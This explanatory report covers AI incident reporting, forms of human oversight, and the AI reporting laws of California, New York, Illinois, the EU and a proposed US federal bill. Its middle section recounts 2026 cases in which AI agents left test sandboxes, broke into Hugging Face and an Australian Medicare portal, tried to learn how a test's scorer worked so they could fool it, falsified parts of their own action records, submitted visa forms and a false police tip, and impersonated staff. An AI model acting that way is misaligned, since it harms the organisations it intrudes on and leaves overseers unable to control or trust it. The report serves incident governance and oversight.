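# National AI incident reporting and mandatory human oversight

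## What AI incidents, reporting systems and human oversight are

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Incident reporting means formally giving information about such events to a body responsible for acting on it, usually a government agency. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop an AI system.

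Governments are deciding how far to make reporting and oversight compulsory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that by November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that people can use for many purposes. In the United States, a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies published more detailed guidance the same month, but it is voluntary.

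### Hazard, near miss and incident

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to read prescriptions and print dosing instructions on labels, and the system sometimes reads "weekly" as "daily". That weakness is a hazard, a condition that makes harm possible whether or not any has occurred. If the system prints "take daily" on a bottle of weekly tablets and the pharmacist spots the mistake before the customer leaves, that is a near miss. The same mistake is an incident if nobody spots it and a patient ends up in hospital after taking seven times the intended dose.

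The longer version of the same paper, Wei and Heim (2025), adds one more stage. While the software is still in its maker's laboratory, the misreading is only a hazard. Once the pharmacies switch the software on, the misreading becomes a "situation", which the paper describes as an incident waiting to happen. The paper groups hazards and situations as "issues" and separates them from near misses and harms, which are events, because issues are harder to detect. People tend to notice a harm or a near miss, but they find a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone only if they look for it, for instance by testing the system or deliberately trying to make it fail.

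People in the field use "incident" and "hazard" inconsistently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident by harm that has actually occurred: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most definitions written for policy also require actual harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events, and Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the OECD's definition of a hazard as any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would include the pharmacist's catch.

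The terms a reporting system uses determine how many events it covers, because near misses far outnumber harms wherever anyone has counted. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate in their review is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Both figures come from medicine, and nobody has yet shown that the proportions are the same for AI.

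### When the system itself crosses the line

The pharmacy software fails at the job its owners gave it. AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing websites or running code, can also fail by doing something outside their job. In October 2026 three US agencies named this kind of failure in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document follows the administration in calling such systems "super intelligence", or SI.

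An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits can be policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implied, and may be meant to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

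The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker instructed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it (prompt injection), the agencies do not treat the agent's obedience as the primary cause of a control incident.

They then contrast the new term with the established "cybersecurity incident", in which a computer system or the information on it is the target, as when someone steals data or knocks a service offline. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. Raunak and Cihon (2026), both NIST staff members, had made a similar distinction that May in *AI Incident Management*, separating cases with "AI as the object" from cases with "AI as the subject". Their second category is much broader than control incidents. It includes criminals misusing a working system and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions, neither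 of which has to involve an agent breaking its operator's limits.

A 2026 case shows the difference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Nobody had hacked the model, and the department said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer considers this a control incident, which seems right. Whether it was also an AI incident in the OECD's sense is doubtful, since the department processed none of the applications and it is hard to name a harm. The pharmacy overdose, by contrast, was clearly an AI incident, but no agent evaded any control.

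An event can fall under both of the agencies' headings. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to has caused both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm in a way its operator forbade, may have caused only a control incident.

### The life of a report

In the case of the hospitalised patient, somebody first has to detect that an AI system was involved. Large AI providers automate much of this detection. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But automated monitors miss many incidents. In one study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. In the pharmacy case, the first person to notice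 might well be a hospital doctor who reads the label on the bottle and has no connection to the pharmacy chain or the software's maker.

The chain's safety officer then triages the incident by finding out whether the software or the prescribing doctor made the error, judging how serious it is, and deciding who must be told. AI incidents have no standard severity scale, so one company may rate an event as severe while another rates it as routine.

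The chain then notifies the authority. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for the most advanced developers, describes this step as a formal, one-way notice sent within a fixed period after the event. It distinguishes the notice from incident response, which starts at once and aims to contain the damage, so the pharmacies should switch the software off before anyone drafts a report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has proposed a standard template for the notice, covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances.

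Few of those facts are certain on the first day. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that the law might require companies to file a short notice of severe incidents soon after discovery and let them amend it later. Such a deadline starts only when someone discovers the incident, which can take a long time. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of the problem in early October. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the time before detection, which was nearly all of the delay.

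Investigators try to explain why the incident described in the notice happened. They use technical records, such as what users entered and what the system did, and organisational records, such as who approved the software and who was responsible for checking it. Sidhu and colleagues describe a method, designed for AI agents, that traces a failure through three kinds of cause. In the pharmacy example, the training data may have contained too few weekly prescriptions (a system factor), the scanner may have cut off part of the page (a contextual factor), or the software may have misread a clear instruction (a cognitive error). The pharmacy chain will be unable to find some of this information or unwilling to look for it, and CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover facts that were not apparent at the time of reporting.

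A finding that stays in one file protects only one pharmacy chain, but if the authority compares reports and finds the same misreading at three other companies, it can warn every pharmacy that uses the software. This works only if the four reports describe the error in comparable terms. Finally, the maker retrains the system, the pharmacies add a second check for weekly medicines, and someone monitors whether the errors stop. Wei and Heim judge that this cycle of learning is still immature in AI, where researchers have not yet agreed on methods of investigation or even on categories.

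### Seven design choices and two aims

A government has to decide how an incident reporting system will work before it starts receiving reports. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American fields (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and reduced the design of a system to seven choices.

| Choice | Options | In the pharmacy case |
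|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability | Stop the misreading everywhere, or penalise whoever let it through |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments; the recipient may or may not be a regulator | The patient, the hospital doctor, the pharmacist, the chain or the software's maker could each file |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | An overdose concerns safety; a hacker altering labels concerns security |
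| Stage of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Only the hospital case, or the pharmacist's catch as well |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Whether the chain faces a penalty for silence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who learns the pharmacist's name |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to other chains, a public notice, an inspection or a fine |

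Proposals for AI incident reporting often omit several of these choices. Only three of the 30 articles that Wei and Heim coded against the framework addressed all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory.

The design of a reporting system depends mostly on whether its goal is learning or accountability. A system built for learning needs many early, frank reports, including reports of near misses from the people who made the mistakes. A pharmacist who clicked past a warning is unlikely to report it to an agency that can fine the pharmacy, so such a system usually promises confidentiality and avoids punishment. By contrast, accountability requires that the authority know who was responsible and be able to act against them, and the public may need to know as well. The two goals conflict when the same document can serve both. Hoefer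 points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, helps those trying to prevent the next incident but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals. They allow that some may manage both in practice, but conclude that a government wanting both may have to build two systems. Aviation in the United States works roughly this way. Pilots can send confidential reports of close calls to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, while airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules also require the investigation of near misses on a no-blame principle.

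### Three forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in cost and in what they ask of people.

The most demanding form of oversight requires a person to approve each decision the AI system proposes before it takes effect, as when a pharmacist reads every label before the bottle leaves the counter. People in the field call this having a human "in the loop". The human time required grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so this approach is practical for a few hundred prescriptions a day but not for an agent that takes thousands of small steps an hour.

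The second arrangement is monitoring with power to intervene (a human "on the loop"). The system acts by itself while people watch and can correct or halt it. The pharmacy chain might have a small team that tracks error rates across all branches and can shut the software down. Much of the federal guidance on agents is about making this arrangement workable, because it is written for those who run agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and to automate some of the enforcement.

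Under institutional control, an organisation or a public authority decides whether to use the system at all, for which purposes and under what conditions, and when to withdraw it. The chain's directors might decide not to use the software for the most dangerous medicines, or a regulator might forbid its use for them. Neither would need to check individual labels. An organisation can have any one of the three kinds of control without the others, so a law that requires "human oversight" is vague unless it specifies which kind.

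Reporting and oversight depend on each other. An incident report is often the first sign that oversight failed. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records of their oversight structures and of how staff approve or escalate decisions, because those records may let investigators tell whether the company's own choices contributed to the harm. In the branch where the patient was harmed, the investigator would want to know whether a pharmacist read the label and missed the error or the chain had told its pharmacists to stop reading labels, because the two findings call for different remedies.

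Oversight supplies much of the information in incident reports, because the people and programs that watch a system raise the alarms and keep the logs. The pharmacist who caught the first wrong label was the only person in a position to report that near miss. If the pharmacist had reprinted the label without telling anyone, the chain would have had no warning of the hospital case a month later. A company that watches its systems badly will have little to report, so it may look safer than a competitor that watches them well.

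## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In six cases between May and October 2026, AI agents that companies were testing, training or using internally acted on other people's websites and computer systems in ways their operators had not intended. Two victims, two developers and one newspaper revealed these cases. No government agency appears to have discovered any of them on its own, including the three agencies whose websites the agents had used.

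### Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The tests ran in a "sandbox", an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out and searched for anything that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into part of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

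Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The news site The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to check what their agents had been doing. On 20 July they found that the agents held credentials Hugging Face had identified as stolen, and told Hugging Face. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

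The alert came eight days after the break-in began, but OpenAI had received warnings well before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the cyber test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and OpenAI resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

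*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the right people did not have all the information. The leaders who handled the 5 July alarm did not know about the agents' message board, or did not grasp what it meant, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI also points out that the test ran without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It later ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That seems an understatement, because someone at OpenAI had seen the central problem about seven weeks before the 19 July alert.

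### The Medicare statistics portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government system three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records,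 personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email that described a "security vulnerability". The email went to the agency's address for security tips from the public, and nobody looked at it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

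The size of its review may explain why OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the break-in, but not why it took at least 29 more to send an email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timeliness and the method of the first disclosure inadequate. OpenAI has apologised to Australia, and the Rapid Review calls its engagement since that first email constructive. The Rapid Review also criticised the government, which had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks. Those procedures did not help officials recognise an unfamiliar kind of incident, which is part of the reason the news spread slowly within the government.

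Meanwhile, outside researchers independently found traces of similar activity. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a web security service that agents had used to widen their access to the internet. The researchers found that agents had targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, and they linked at least some of the wider activity to OpenAI. Those dates fall after the failed attempt in the parliamentary documents, so these may have been further attempts. The researchers' earliest firm evidence of agents using the service in this way dates from 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

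### Gemini and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Irregular, an outside firm that tests models for several AI developers, ran the exercise. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had unintentionally given the model internet access. Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. Sabin mentions no damage to any of them.

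Irregular says it notified the "relevant labs" in late July. Google confirmed the events on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says its security team contacted the three affected companies, but the date is not public.

Google kept silent about the episode because it did not regard it as "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) says Google called it a case of "mistaken identity", relaying reporting by *The Verge* and the *Journal*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately". This may well be right about the model's behaviour, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing, because a company has much the same interest in knowing that an agent got into its systems whether the agent was disobedient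 or confused.

Anthropic had faced a similar decision and chose to publish its findings. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted it to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, Irregular's test environment. The models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the Gemini case involved the same security issues as the incidents at other developers. Anthropic published on 30 July, 50 days before Google confirmed the Gemini case.

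### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Two further cases came from Anthropic, which found both in late September. The first involved the practice form that would not load. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department about the applications on 8 October. The department had processed none of them.

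In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in the tip form, saying it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

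Anthropic attributes the false tip to a gap in its instructions. They forbade the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but included no rule about ordinary forms.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of these and other cases. The account says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had disclosed earlier. It also says that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. It does not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the public learned the number of visa applications from the State Department official.

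A White House task force described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic's description fits the outcome better, since 20 unprocessed forms and one message in a spam folder did little harm. But Anthropic did not prevent the worse outcome that was possible in Philadelphia. The tip went to spam for reasons officials have not explained, and a detective who had read it might have spent days looking for the witness. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

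### Epoch AI's website

The most recent case also arose from a test by an outside evaluator. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, described it in an incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The report covers three events in October 2026 during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed the group's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. Three months earlier, the Hugging Face intrusion had shown evaluators that agents could get out of a test and into another organization's systems.

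### Dates and delays

In the tables below, detection means when the developer found out what its agents had done. The delays for Hugging Face are measured from 11 July, when the break-in began. Where only a month or part of a month is known, the delay is a range.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to affected party or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face, which already knew of the intrusion | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
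| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | September; day not known |
| Three companies (Google) | May; days not known | Late July at the latest, when Irregular notified developers | Not known | 18 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August; days not known | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
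| Epoch AI (Trajectory Labs test) | October; days not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to public disclosure | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) | The victim, then the developer |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 3 months | The developer |
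| Three companies | Up to about 3 months | Not known | 110 to 140 days | Journalists |
| Visa applications | About 4 months for the first, 3 to 9 weeks for the rest | About 1 to 2 weeks | 4 to 5 months for the first, 6 to 10 weeks for the rest | The developer |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days | The developer |
| Epoch AI | Not known | Not known | Not known | The victim |

The Philadelphia case took 81 days to reach the authorities, and the Medicare case in Australia took 83. Anthropic was unaware of the Philadelphia incident for most of that time, so a reporting deadline would have been of little use. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least a third of the 83 days, and a deadline could have brought it to the authorities' attention most of a month sooner.

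The public learned of an incident within a week only in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had a security team able to catch the intruder. Services Australia also has a security team, but the agency learned of its break-in from OpenAI. The Philadelphia police received the false tip in July and had no way to tell that a machine had written it.

Finding such events afterwards takes a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later and much larger search, in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and in August found an incident from January. The outlet judges that few other developers could run a search on that scale. It also reports that researchers had identified at least ten websites that OpenAI's agents used but OpenAI had not disclosed. The six cases are therefore a poor guide to how often this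 happens, because they come mostly from companies that searched for incidents, and a developer that never searched its records would have no cases in the tables.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings on the Hugging Face intrusion. It also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. OpenAI had planned on two days but asked them back twice. The second time was to give them a fuller set of records, after they had pointed out gaps.

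METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI said on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and in its August summary it still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent with that aim. Without outsiders on site, OpenAI's account would probably have been the only one.

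In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they had done, which matters for any investigation that relies on an AI system's own records. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The agreed scope left out the earlier events in training, the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except the basic terms of the engagement. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often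 unreliable.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, by its own estimate. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

These limits left the company's conduct mostly unexamined, although the agents' conduct is well documented. No independent party has publicly explained why the observations of late May did not reach the people in charge in July, or assessed whether the on-call staff had good reason to let the test continue on 27 June and whether the new safeguards are adequate. The public has OpenAI's account of these points, which METR did not see before publication and did not try to verify. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

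Similar questions remain about Anthropic's incidents at Irregular, and Anthropic has promised its own independent review by METR. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that Anthropic had not said whether anyone at either company noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The office also asks whether anyone collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them.

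The public knows more about the Australian government's side of the Medicare case than about OpenAI's, because a senator asked for the government's records and a minister released them. Those records include the minute Services Australia began sweeping the inbox. No comparable record is public for the 29 days before that email, when OpenAI knew about the break-in but Services Australia did not.

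## The case for a narrow legal duty to report severe harm

The Australian government might have learned of the Medicare break-in sooner under a law with a reporting deadline, but only if the law covered that kind of event. Such laws in American states apply only to developers of the most powerful models, who must report a short list of grave events to a state agency. The European Union's rules cover many more companies, but they too require a report only after serious harm.

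The California Legislature gave its reasons in the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so the legislature made some reporting compulsory. It also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though it accepted that those companies' models might become dangerous later and that the state might then need another law.

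### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and other legislatures have copied most of its wording. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
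- Harm follows from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring.

The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is very high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

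Deception is the only reporting trigger that requires no harm, but it must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer need not report that its model lied to its overseers in a test built to see whether it would. If the model tells the same lie during ordinary work, the developer must still decide whether the lie shows a greater danger of mass death or enormous damage.

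The threshold for loss of control is much lower, since one injured person is enough. But the Act does not define "loss of control", so the developer has to judge whether a given failure qualifies.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public records law does not apply to the reports, because legislators feared that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may still share them with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office must also produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

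Under SB 53, a "large" frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine for those that fail to.

### New York and Illinois

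New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of California's 15 days. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the public cannot request them. The maximum penalty, again only for large developers, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

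Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same four triggers, 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's law, and it also keeps the reports confidential. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

Lawyers differ on when the Illinois reporting duty begins. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date and 2028 as the start of many of its duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reporting among the duties that start in 2028. But the Act sets the 2028 date for safety frameworks and independent audits, and its section on incident reports has no such date, so reporting probably begins in January 2027. Until then, California's is the only one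 of the three state duties in force.

### Why keep the duty this small

Supporters of a narrow duty can argue that it gives companies legal certainty. A company knows how much computing power it used and how much revenue it earned, so it can tell in advance whether the law covers it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these thresholds every year and to favor definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. It is also easier to establish that someone died or was injured than that an event could plausibly have led to harm.

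Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses this example to argue that the phrase "critical safety incident" could run into the same trouble. It notes that nobody has agreed on how to evaluate loss of control. This seems a fair criticism of the state laws too. They define the amount of harm precisely but are vague about the AI system's behaviour, which companies and regulators are most likely to dispute.

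The duty is also easy to comply with. The state forms have four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer can correct or add to its report later. Each state also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has designated one, so companies would not have to meet several sets of requirements.

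A high threshold also protects the agency from trivial reports. Officials in all three states must review every report a developer files. A duty to report near misses could overwhelm a small office if near misses outnumber harms in AI as heavily as they do in medicine.

The threshold may be too high, though. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no agent breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November 2026. If that is right, SB 53 did not clearly require any company to report the best-known AI failures of the law's first year.

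Narrow bills are also easier to pass. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that took much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions. In Congress, Senator Jerry Moran's bill is narrower still, covering only incident reporting. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, says Moran believes separating reporting from broader AI legislation could help it win bipartisan support.

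Finally, legislators can widen a narrow law once they have some experience with it. They could borrow wording from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which already use a slightly wider definition. It covers theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt.

But California's annual review concerns only which models and developers the law covers, not which events they must report. New York and Illinois require their agencies to recommend any changes to the law, which could include changes to the list of events. Even there, the agencies will have to judge whether the list is too narrow partly from the reports they receive. An agency that received no reports could not tell from its own files whether nothing serious had happened or whether serious events had fallen outside the list.

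### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, shows how legislators might widen the duty. It uses the states' four triggers but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, loss of control and theft of a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers would then require no harm, and that the sponsors shortened the deadline from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours.

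Developers would report confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a developer that failed to report for 30 days could be fined $30 million. Unlike the state penalties, this one would apply to every frontier developer.

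The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It records that the House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to two committees that day, and it shows no further step by early September. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

The bill could also make the duty harder to widen later. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, so covering smaller developers would take another act of Congress. The sponsors also want a single national standard to replace what they call a "patchwork" of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* objects that the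 bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The promise to widen the law later is weaker if Congress also stops states from trying wider laws.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and both depend on the term "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms:

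- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One badly injured person is enough to trigger the duty, whereas California's catastrophic-risk trigger requires more than 50. The word "indirectly" extends the duty to cases where a person acted on the system's output, such as when a pharmacist hands over a bottle with the wrong label. But the incident must lead to the harm, so a near miss does not count.

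The European Union's Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. It has no revenue threshold. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority must tell the European Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must also investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. The American state laws contain no comparable duty to investigate.

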